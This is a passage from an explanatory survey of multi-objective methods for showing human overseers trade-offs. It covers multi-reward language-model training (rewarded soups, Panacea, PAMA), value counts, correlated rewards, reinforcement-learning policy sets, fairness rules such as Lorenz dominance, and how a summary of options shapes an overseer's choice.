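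Rankings and trade-off limits are easier to undo if the overseer applies them to a finished set of options, because dropping the rule brings back everything it removed. A steered search may never have generated the missing options. However, R-NSGA-II accepts several aspiration points at once, so an overseer can add one they don't expect to like and see which options the search finds.

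## Language models trained on several rewards

Developers who train a language model on several objectives usually express their preferences before training by giving each objective a weight. According to *SAW* (2026), standard practice is to keep these weights fixed. This yields only one model, so developers can't see what other weights would have produced. Some researchers have therefore tried to produce a front of models.

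### Training against a reward

People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score, using the S-shaped formula from the previous section for the chance that someone prefers one option to another. The developer then adjusts the language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the average of

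r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this response, and π₀(y | x) is that probability before this stage of training. The second term discourages large changes to the model, and β sets how strongly it does so.

With separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, r is usually a weighted sum of their scores. The weights can change the model's answers. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, asked their model how cars get stolen. It refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness and described the methods with all the weight on helpfulness. They argue that no single weighting suits everyone, since children need a very safe assistant, while chemists already know the hazards and need useful answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that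 a single combined reward favours whichever objectives are easiest to improve.

### Averaging separate models

The simplest way to get a front is to train a new model for every weight vector. With two rewards and steps of 0.1, this takes 11 models. With ten rewards and the same step size, it takes 92,378, which is also the number of directions NSGA-III uses for ten objectives with ten divisions.

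Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, needed only one training run per reward. They trained copies of the same starting model, each on a different reward, and then averaged the copies' parameters. If θᵢ is the list of parameters of the copy trained on reward i, the blended model has the parameters

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

where the shares λᵢ add up to 1. An overseer can change the shares without any more training.

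This works well if the blended model scores at least as high on every reward as the same blend of the copies' scores. Radiotherapy plans have a similar property because doses add up, but a language model's behaviour isn't a simple sum of its parameters. Rame and colleagues therefore treat the property as a working hypothesis. They prove that it holds approximately in a simplified setting where the copies stay close together, and note that it fails for models trained from scratch.

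Most of their language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and two rewards. For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They compared the blends with models trained separately for different weights, using a reversed hypervolume, which is the area the front fails to reach, so smaller is better. The blends scored 0.367 and the separate models 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the blends were slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186.

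The language model experiment with the most rewards used four, for a general assistant, and tested only the equal average of the four copies. All four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate and differed only in how they were built, so the experiment shows little about four conflicting values. *VC-Soup* (2026), a later method of the same kind, is motivated by the problem that merging models trained on inconsistent values makes the result worse.

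### One model with adjustable weights

Panacea trains a single model that takes the weight vector as an input. It leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to each layer. If W₀ is a layer's original table of parameters, the new table is

W = W₀ + C + s(λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂ + … + λₘDₘ)

C contains changes that help with every objective, Dᵢ contains changes specific to objective i, λᵢ is the weight on that objective, and s is a scale that the program learns for each table. During training, the program repeatedly draws a random weight vector, puts it into this formula, and improves C, s and the Dᵢ for the objective with those weights. The parameters change linearly with the weights, much as they do in rewarded soups, but Panacea's training includes the mixtures, whereas rewarded soups trains only on single objectives and relies on the mixtures working without further training.

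Zhong and colleagues proved that Panacea recovers the whole front, but they assumed that the small correction is flexible enough to reach the best possible result for every weight vector. An overseer would mostly want to know whether that assumption holds.

With Llama models of 7 billion parameters and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea's hypervolume was 60% to 80% larger than that of rewarded soups. Its front was also better than that of 11 separately trained models. Zhong and colleagues then went up to ten objectives with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

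| Objectives | Hypervolume, rewarded soups | Hypervolume, Panacea | Ratio | Equivalent gain per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 28% |

Zhong and colleagues say that Panacea's lead in hypervolume grows with the number of objectives, reaching an order of magnitude at ten. But hypervolume multiplies lengths together, so a set that extends 28% further along each of ten axes has about 12 times the volume (1.28¹⁰ ≈ 12). The last column removes this effect, and the lead there is roughly constant from four objectives to ten.

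There are two further reasons for caution about the claim of ten dimensions. First, the experiment used no reward models. The ten objectives were styles, such as humorous, philosophical, formal and sycophantic. Zhong and colleagues asked a model to write answers in each style, trained on those answers, and measured how well the trained model predicted new text in the same style. Second, they tested 715 weight vectors in steps of 0.25. The weights sum to 1, so every vector gave zero weight to at least six of the ten objectives. The results don't show how the model behaves when all ten objectives have nonzero weight.

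### Finding one balanced model

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that returns a single model. PAMA builds on an older approach that searches, at each training step, for a parameter change that improves every objective. When no such change exists, the model is *Pareto stationary*. Every model on the Pareto front has this property, but some models off the front do too.

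The older approach has to compare the effects of all the objectives on billions of parameters. PAMA instead compares *advantages*, which measure how much better than expected a response scores on each reward. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, He and Maghsudi estimate that balancing the objectives takes about 10 operations instead of 10¹², not counting the rest of the training.

PAMA first replaces negative advantages with zero. He and Maghsudi's formula then uses the smallest of a response's advantages. If the formula is applied to one response at a time, a response contributes to training only if it is better than expected on every reward. If each advantage were positive half the time, independently of the others, one response in four would contribute with two rewards, but only one in 1,024 with ten. With many rewards, the method might therefore have few useful responses, for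 the same reason that few options are dominated when there are many objectives.

PAMA's main experiments used only two rewards at a time, on models with 125 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. One reward was always for length, and the other was for positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. PAMA usually did better on both than a fixed weighted sum, but it still gives an overseer one model and doesn't show the alternatives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method between the two kinds, which maximizes one objective while keeping the others above chosen limits. Each choice of limits gives one model, so an overseer who wants a front has to repeat the training with different limits.

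### Five objectives on Llama models

In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied *bilevel* learning, in which one optimization problem contains another. The inner problem trains a model on a mixture of datasets, and the outer problem chooses the mixture so that the trained model does well on several tests. Their five objectives were tests based on HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, the test measured how well the model predicted responses rated highly on it.

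They combined the five results with a Chebyshev scalarization and trained a model for each of several weight vectors. The table compares the hypervolume with that of two earlier methods, MOML and MoCo.

| Llama model | New method | MOML | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.0247 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000166 |
| 3 billion parameters | 4.87 | 0.848 | 0.00085 |

They also ran the new method on an 8-billion-parameter model and plotted the results without giving a hypervolume.

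On the 3B model, the new method's hypervolume is about 5,700 times MoCo's. But Zhang and colleagues also used a measure like the approximation within epsilon from the section on dams, and by that measure MoCo's results are within a factor of 1.24 of the new method's on every objective. The two measures differ so much because a set that is barely better than the corner on one objective has almost no hypervolume, however well it does on the other four.

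The front is sparse. In the 3B and 8B runs, each weight vector put 0.96 on one objective and 0.01 on each of the others, so an overseer would see five models, none trained for a balance. One of the five 3B models had 75% of the full set's hypervolume. The training data also came in only two sets, one with high average ratings and one with low, so a single number describes how they were mixed. If that number fully determined the trained model, the five-objective front would be only a curve.

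### How many objectives the experiments use

Experiments typically use two or three objectives. Zhang and colleagues chose HelpSteer because most other datasets have no more than three. *FIRM* (2025) describes a test with helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness as "higher-dimensional". *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also uses two and three objectives. It places the hypervolume's reference point just below the worst score obtained by any method compared, so adding a worse method would change every other method's hypervolume. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable.

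*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, 2026) used up to four rewards. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used a reward model with 19 outputs, but trained on pairs of them and measured the results on five.

| Study | Largest model, in parameters | Objectives | What an overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues | 7 billion | 2, with one test of 4 | Any blend |
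| Zhong and colleagues | 8 billion | 2 to 5, and 10 | Any weight vector |
| He and Maghsudi | 7 billion | 2 | One model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion | 5 | One model per weight vector |
| Olaleye | 1.5 billion | 2 to 4 | One model |

Panacea handles ten objectives, the most in any of these studies, with the reservations above. Only Rewarded soups and Panacea give the overseer a continuous range of models. Their controls resemble the sliders in radiotherapy, except that the overseer sets a weight rather than a result such as the dose, and so has to test the model to find out what it does.

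### How many values there are

Most lists of values that people might want a language model to respect are longer than this. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) counted the values that Anthropic's AI assistant Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations from February 2025, all of which required it to do more than state facts. They had Claude itself label the values in its responses, such as "transparency" or "patient wellbeing". They found 3,307 different values, which they grouped by similarity of meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally 5.

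In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used a language model to suggest reasons for 18,319 choices people had made between two responses, which gave 4,469 distinct preferences. They merged similar preferences into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

| List | Number of items |
|---|---|
| The "helpful, harmless, honest" framework that guided Claude's training | 3 |
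| HelpSteer's rated qualities | 5 |
| Shalom Schwartz's basic human values | 10 or 19, depending on the version |
| Outputs of the reward model ArmoRM | 19 |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues' categories | 21 |
| Milton Rokeach's human values | 36 |
| Huang and colleagues' values | 3,307, or 266, 26 or 5 clusters |

The 3,307 labels overstate the number of separate objectives, since many overlap and three quarters of them each appear less than 0.04% of the time. But rare values can be important, and Huang and colleagues' examples of them include "national security". The 21 categories understate the number. They contain more than 89% of the 4,469 labels, which Vodrahalli and colleagues describe as more than 89% of the variation in preferences. Dropping everything below 1% also excludes any value that seldom comes up, however much is at stake when it does.

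Even with 19 or 21 objectives, dominance rules out almost no options if the objectives are unrelated. As an earlier section showed, 999 of 1,000 random options are on the front with 20 unrelated objectives.

A single conversation involves fewer values. Huang and colleagues found an average of four in Claude's side of each conversation. But there are 14,950 ways to choose four of the 26 clusters, so a separate small front for each kind of conversation would give an overseer far too many to review, even if many of these combinations never occur.

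### Correlated rewards

The effective number of objectives is smaller if the rewards rise and fall together. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, measured how closely each of the other four ratings followed helpfulness, in the original HelpSteer and in a newer collection with better responses and more raters:

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
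|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so they are almost the same objective. Sheppard's formula, which assumes bell curves, implies that one of two random responses would be better on both about 89% of the time. Coherence hardly distinguishes the newer responses, because nearly all of them are coherent. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward model performed similarly on complexity and verbosity, and quite differently on the other three. HelpSteer's five objectives therefore probably act more like two or three.

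*Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) scores the actions of software agents on five qualities. All the correlations between them are below 0.47, which the paper takes as a sign of independence. That conclusion is too strong, because if every correlation were close to 0.5, one of two random actions would dominate the other about a third of the time, compared with one time in 16 if the qualities were independent.

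Rewards can also correlate because they share a bias. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs trained on eight datasets. Most of the outputs correlated strongly with verbosity, so the model was partly rewarding length through outputs meant to measure other qualities. Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected this by subtracting just enough of the verbosity score from each output to make its correlation with verbosity zero.

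This kind of correction can make a front much larger. Suppose 18 rewards correlate at 0.5 with each other only because they all favour long answers. The probability that one of two random responses dominates the other is then 2/19, or about 11%. Removing the shared preference for length makes the rewards unrelated, and the probability falls to 1 in 131,072. ArmoRM avoids the problem by combining its 19 scores into one instead of producing a front. A small network sets the weights for each prompt, for example giving safety more weight when a question looks dangerous and less for a maths problem.

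Correlated rewards also distort weighted sums, because the sum counts whatever they share more than once. Olaleye's method removes the overlap before adding the rewards. With three and four rewards, it raised the average reward during training by almost 4%, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. When two rewards were nearly identical, the method pushed the one with the smaller weight down. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead reduces the weight of any reward that correlates strongly with others. Its formula treats positive and negative correlations the same, so a safety reward that conflicts with the rest loses weight just as a duplicate would.

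All these figures come from samples of individual responses or actions, but an overseer chooses between trained models. A response that is better in one way tends to be better in others too, which raises the correlations. Among models already on the front, none is better than another in every way, and the same qualities may conflict, as connectivity and sediment transport did in the Amazon.

### Grouping values under a few headings

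One reply is that an overseer doesn't need to see thousands of values, because they fall under a few broader ones. An overseer could compare models on Huang and colleagues' five top-level groups of values (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal). With 1,000 options and five unrelated objectives, only 157 options are on the front.

Grouping objectives replaces many trade-offs with an average inside each group, and whoever defines the groups sets the weights. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight AI models with forced choices between Schwartz's ten values. His theory groups security, tradition and conformity as "conservation". Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured security in 78% of its choices, tradition in 45% and conformity in 44%, an average of 56%. A model that favoured each of the three 56% of the time would get the same group score, despite favouring security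 much less often and the other two more often.

Grouping can also remove options that an overseer would want. Suppose two models are equal on everything except two protective values:

| Model | Child safety | Patient wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| G | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

Neither model dominates the other on the separate values, but F dominates G when the values are averaged. A hospital choosing from the grouped front would therefore never see G, the model that is better for patients.

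Huang and colleagues' clusters contain values with similar meanings, but a model that does well on one value may do badly on another in the same cluster. "Autonomy", for example, means something different for a patient, a learner and a team at work. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that even "concise" means different things in different topics. In computer science, it often refers to short code.

An overseer can avoid some of this by using the groups only to organize the display. The program would compute dominance on all the separate values and let the overseer open a group to see its members. Grouping then wouldn't remove any options from the front, but the front would stay as large as it was before.

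### Values as hard limits

Another reply is that some values, such as not helping anyone build a weapon, shouldn't be traded against others. If they are treated as limits that every candidate model must meet, they no longer affect the choice between those models. With 1,000 options and ten unrelated objectives, turning three of the objectives into limits that every option passes would reduce the front from 765 options to 401.

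This works best for rules that a model either follows or breaks. But a developer can only measure how often a model breaks a rule in tests, so someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. A stricter limit may make the model refuse more harmless requests, so trying several limits brings back the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Many strict limits at once can also rule out every model, as the thresholds for the Colorado River showed.

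A limit can also hide large differences among the models that meet it. Suppose models must refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests. One model refuses 91% and scores 80 for helpfulness, while another refuses 99% and scores 79. If refusals count only towards the limit, the first model dominates the second, and the overseer never learns that giving up one point of helpfulness would have reduced the number of dangerous answers by almost 90%. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the refusal rate as an objective even after setting a minimum for it. The limit then simplifies the front only by removing the models that fall below it.

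## Showing an overseer a set of agent policies

The overseer in the refusal example missed a difference that someone had at least measured. Two robots or self-driving cars can also behave very differently in ways that none of their scores measure.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing its action in each situation. Each objective has its own reward, and a policy's score on an objective is the total reward it collects in a run, averaged over runs. Training produces many policies with different trade-offs, and a person picks one to use.

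### Policies that are best for some weighting

An overseer who judges policies by a weighted sum of the objectives only needs to see a *convex coverage set*. It contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights and leaves out the rest, including policies in dents of the front.

If an overseer's preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, the set of policies they need to see can be far smaller than the Pareto front. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, repeat an example in which an agent makes a series of two-way decisions. One way to build such a case is to let the agent give 1 point to either of two objectives, then 2 points, then 4, and so on. The total is always the same and every policy splits it differently, so all the policies are on the front. But they lie on a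 straight line, so for any weighted sum, one of the two end policies is at least as good as all the others.

| Decisions | Policies on the Pareto front | Policies needed in the coverage set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 |

An overseer who wants a roughly even split in every run needs one of the policies in between, but the coverage set contains none of them.

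The saving also depends on the front being straight. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three cases with two objectives. One policy is enough if the objectives agree, and two are enough if they conflict along a straight line. If the front bulges outwards, the set also needs policies in the middle. On a smooth bulge, every policy is best for some weights, so the coverage set is as large as the front.

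### Training only a few policies

Zhang and colleagues avoid a large set by fixing the number of *basis policies* in advance. Their program starts with that many random policies and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random weight vector.
2. Let the policies act, and record the runs.
3. Assign each run to the policy that scores best on it under those weights.
4. Update each policy using only the runs assigned to it.

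Step 4 prevents training for one trade-off from degrading a policy that serves another. On three simulated robots, the resulting hypervolume was 3% to 14% larger than that of the best earlier method in the comparison. When the number of basis policies was varied from two to five, three policies gave the largest hypervolume for two of the robots, and five gave the largest for the other.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a weighted sum, no mixture of the basis policies beats the best single one. Changing the weights therefore either has no effect or switches to a different basis policy, so an overseer with three basis policies has three behaviours to choose from.

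They also measured how well mixtures of a few policies could reproduce the best policies for other weights. In a small artificial problem, the average gap fell from 0.186 with three policies to almost zero with 21. For Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, it fell only from 0.443 with three to 0.231 with 15. Yet three policies gave the largest hypervolume for Hopper, so a set can score well on hypervolume while missing much of the possible behaviour.

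### Similar scores, different behaviour

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a submarine that collects treasure. Its two objectives are the value of the treasure and the time taken to reach it. Because there is treasure on both sides of the starting point, policies with very similar scores can travel in opposite directions. If the waters on the left belong to a hostile country, the direction matters far more than a small difference in time. But the designer may not have known about the border, and the front shows only treasure value and time, so the overseer can't tell from it which direction a policy takes.

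They propose a way to find such cases:

1. Record 50 runs of each policy on the front.
2. Use a neural network to condense each run into three numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers, and average these for each policy.
3. Check whether each policy's two nearest neighbours by score are also near it in behaviour, and the reverse.
4. Line the policies up along the front. For each consecutive pair, plot the distance in behaviour against the distance in scores.
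5. Watch recordings of the pairs that are close in score but far apart in behaviour.

Step 3 gives two measures. *Continuity* is high if policies with similar scores also behave alike, and *trustworthiness* is high if policies that behave alike also have similar scores. Both are 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 if scores and behaviour are unrelated.

| Task | Objectives | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
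|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasure on both sides | 2 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasure along one slope | 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot (80 policies) | 2 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper (160 policies) | 3 | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the first task, the scores are almost useless for telling which policies behave alike. The Hopper figures are averages over 160 policies, so they can look reassuring even if some policies are exceptions. Policies 50 and 51 stood out in the plot from step 4. In the recordings, policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51 stays upright and moves smoothly. For HalfCheetah, the differences between the two policies inspected were hard to see.

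A short list that covers the range of scores can therefore leave out the difference an overseer cares about. A rule based on distances between scores would treat policies 50 and 51 as near-duplicates and would probably list only one. Someone who plans to use the robot around people might much prefer the smooth one, but can't ask for it without knowing it exists. The dominance filter could remove the smooth policy even earlier, if it scored slightly lower on every objective. The diagnostic would then miss it too, because it examines only policies on the front.

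The obvious fix is to make smoothness an objective. Mone and colleagues recommend adding objectives in this way when an inspection finds something important, though they note that a movement style can be hard to express as a reward. Each extra objective also tends to enlarge the front. The diagnostic doesn't separate important differences from unimportant ones, so a person has to judge every pair it flags. It may also miss some pairs when there are more than two objectives, because the policies then have no natural order along the front.

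### Grouping policies by scores and behaviour

An earlier paper, *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024), sorts the whole set of policies into groups so that an overseer can compare groups instead of single policies. It represents a policy's behaviour by the five most important situations that come up in 50 runs. A situation is important if the choice of action makes a big difference to future reward. For a car, a vehicle braking just ahead would be much more important than an empty road.

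The method then measures two distances between policies, one between their scores and one between their five situations. An evolutionary program called PAN (Pareto-Set Analysis) searches for groupings in which, by both measures, policies are close to their own group and far from the others. Fitting the scores conflicts with fitting the behaviour, so PAN returns a front of groupings that trade one off against the other.

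Osika and colleagues compared PAN with k-medoids, a standard method that builds each group around a typical member and can use only one of the two distances at a time. They measured the hypervolume of each front of groupings, which can be at most 4:

| Task | PAN | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Robot arm | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Mining cart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

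PAN was clearly better than k-medoids only on the lunar lander. It also offers groupings that compromise between fitting the scores and fitting the behaviour, whereas on the highway task every k-medoids grouping fitted only one or the other.

The highway task had three objectives: drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. Training with 1,000 different weight vectors produced only 12 non-dominated policies. All 12 avoided collisions, so the choice was between speed and keeping right. Groups based on scores overlapped with groups based on behaviour little more than they would by chance. For example, three of the fastest policies had similar scores, but two overtook freely and the third kept well back from the car in front.

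One weakness is that the distance in behaviour compares the five situations position by position, so two policies with the same situations in a different order look different. The overseer also has to choose a grouping before choosing a policy, because PAN returned ten groupings of the 12 highway policies. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical overseers only one typical policy from each group. But in the group with the three fast policies, the typical one might overtake freely, and the overseer would not learn about the cautious one.

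### Explaining a single policy's trade-off

A different kind of summary explains which habits produce a policy's scores. In the HalfCheetah task, long leaps make the robot faster but use more energy than short strides. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) measure how much each habit contributes to the trade-off. For a given set of weights, they record 25 runs, cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and group similar pieces. They then train one new policy on all the recordings, and others on the recordings with one group left out.

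Suppose leaving out the leaps lowers the score for speed by a share d₁ and the score for saving energy by a share d₂, where a negative share means a rise. With weights w₁ and w₂, the influence of the leaps on the trade-off is

|w₁d₁ − w₂d₂|

With equal weights, a 20% fall in speed and a 10% improvement in energy saving give an influence of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If both scores fall by 20%, the influence is zero. Rajapakse and colleagues chose this measure because a drop on every objective may only mean the new policy had worse data to learn from.

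An overseer could use the result to judge whether a policy is fast for an acceptable reason. But the method requires a separate round of training for every group of pieces and every set of weights. Rajapakse and colleagues used three robots with two objectives each and three sets of weights. With ten objectives, even the coarse grid from the Panacea tests would require 715 sets of weights.

### Keeping the policies that share benefits evenly

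Sometimes each objective is the benefit to one group of people. An overseer who wants to treat the groups fairly can then rule out many policies without giving the groups weights. Suppose the scores of the five flats were instead the benefits of five bus policies to three neighbourhoods:

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Running totals, lowest score first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2, 5, 14 | 4.7 |
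| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4, 10, 16 | 5.3 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2, 4, 13 | 4.3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4, 9, 17 | 5.7 |
| E | 1 | 8 | 6 | 1, 7, 15 | 5.0 |

All five are on the Pareto front. *Lorenz dominance* compares the running totals instead of the original scores. These totals are the benefit to the worst-off neighbourhood, to the two worst-off together, and to all three. B is at least as good as A, C and E on every total, so only B and D remain.

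The rule favours even distributions because moving benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, raises some running totals and lowers none. The rule is like the earlier method that ranked objectives by importance, but it always puts the worst-off group first.

Michailidis and colleagues add a setting, λ, that makes the rule less strict. Their version compares policies by λ times the sorted scores plus (1 − λ) times the running totals. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted scores, and among the five bus policies it removes only C. They prove that the resulting list is always part of the Pareto front and that raising λ never removes a policy from the list. An overseer who finds the list too narrow can therefore raise λ.

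To test the idea, they trained agents to plan a transport line through Xi'an in China. They divided the city into two to ten groups by house prices, and each objective was the share of one group's travel demand that the line served. They compared their method with a similar one that uses ordinary dominance.

- With up to three groups, ordinary dominance led to fewer than ten policies, but with ten groups it led to more than 60. The basic Lorenz version stayed below ten throughout.
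- With more than four groups, the Lorenz version also had the larger hypervolume, although it aims at only part of the front. The ordinary method had too many different policies to learn, and its hypervolume collapsed above seven groups.

These are the sets the programs found after 30,000 training steps, so they may differ from the true fronts. Lorenz dominance also doesn't guarantee a short list. In theory, the number of remaining policies can grow exponentially, and one variant in the same tests kept almost as many policies as the ordinary method once there were more than six groups.

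The rule can also keep very unequal policies. With two groups, a policy that scores (8, 0) has running totals of 0 and 8, while one that scores (3, 4) has totals of 3 and 7. Neither dominates the other, so an overseer would still see a policy that gives one group nothing.

### A portfolio for many ideas of welfare

People who agree that every group counts equally can still disagree about how much extra attention the worst-off should get. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, build a short list that serves a whole range of views on this. If x₁ to x_N are the benefits to N groups, they measure welfare by

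((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_N^p)/N)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which gives very low scores more weight. As p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the benefit to the worst-off group.

A *portfolio* is α-approximate if, for every p up to 1, it contains a policy with at least a fraction α of the highest possible welfare for that p. For the bus policies, D alone is enough for α = 0.98. It has the highest average, ties with B on the worst-off neighbourhood, and is never more than 2% below the best policy for values of p between those two cases.

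The algorithm starts with a policy that suits very low values of p and works upwards:

1. As p rises, the welfare that a given policy provides never falls. The policy therefore stays good enough until the best possible welfare has risen well above its starting level.
2. The algorithm adds a new policy only after the best possible welfare has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α, except perhaps at the end.
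3. If the largest reward is κ times the smallest, the best possible welfare can rise by a factor of at most κ over the whole range.

The portfolio therefore needs at most about 1 + 2 ln κ/ln(1/α) policies. With κ = 10, this is about 45 policies for α = 0.9 and about 8 for α = 0.5. The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, because the portfolio has to cover only one varying quantity, p. The short lists that cover a whole front, by contrast, grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

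In experiments, much smaller portfolios were enough. The table shows the lowest share of the best welfare that each portfolio reached across the values of p tested.

| Policies | Aid after a disaster (12 groups) | Health calls to mothers | Taxi routes (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 61% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | not tested |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | 99% |

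Five policies picked at random reached only 63% in the disaster task and 64% in the health task, which used data from a programme in India that phones mothers with medical advice. Kim and colleagues chose from ready-made pools of 10,000 disaster policies and 200 health policies, so 100% means as good as the best in the pool. Training each policy from scratch would take far more work, since the algorithm solved 62 optimization problems to find the five disaster policies. A version that solved only five problems reached 92%.

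The guarantee covers only overseers who give every group equal weight. In the disaster task, the smallest group had 36 people and the largest 2,782, so the ordinary average counted a person in the smallest group about 77 times as much as one in the largest. If the first neighbourhood has the city's only hospital, an overseer might reasonably want bus policy A, which gives that neighbourhood 9 points, but they would not see A using either the portfolio or Lorenz dominance.

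### Whoever writes the summary shapes the choice

Hayes and colleagues object that a single reward leaves the trade-offs to the developer. Showing the overseer a set of policies is supposed to answer this objection. But a developer who also shortens the set keeps some of that responsibility, because they decide which objectives count, how to measure behaviour, how many groups to form and which policy represents each group.

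This influence can be very large. Suppose a developer shows the overseer three of the 12 highway policies and knows how the overseer would rank all 12. The developer can get any policy chosen except the overseer's two least favourite, by showing it with two that the overseer likes less. The overseer could end up with their tenth choice and still feel that they had chosen freely. A developer can also have a similar effect unintentionally, by picking a summary rule that leaves out the overseer's favourites.

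An approximation guarantee limits the developer's influence without requiring the overseer to look at every policy. With an α-approximate portfolio for α = 0.9, an overseer whose values fit the formula loses at most 10% of the best welfare (a regret ratio of at most 0.1), whichever policies the developer leaves out. The guarantee doesn't protect an overseer whose values don't fit the formula, or who cares about something that isn't an objective.

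The other methods include partial safeguards. PAN offers several groupings and shows how well each fits the scores and the behaviour. The overseer can use λ to widen a list that seems too narrow. The diagnostic from Mone and colleagues highlights differences that the scores hide. These safeguards work only if the overseer has the tools and the full set of policies, not just a finished list. None of them requires anyone independent of the developer to check what the summary left out. A second analyst could do this by summarizing the same set with different settings and telling the overseer which policies appear in only one version.

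There is no direct evidence on how well any of this works with people. Kim and colleagues, Osika and colleagues, Michailidis and colleagues, and Mone and colleagues report no experiment in which a human overseer chose a policy from a summary. Mone and colleagues watched the recordings themselves. The workshop with Colorado water managers came closer, but all participants saw the same 20 hand-picked plans, so it couldn't show how much the selection of plans affected their choices.

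Osika and colleagues call user studies a critical next step and propose comparing different ways of presenting the same policies. To measure how much the summary influences people's choices, researchers would also have to ask different people to choose from different short lists drawn from the same set, then show everyone the full set and count how many wanted to change their choice.
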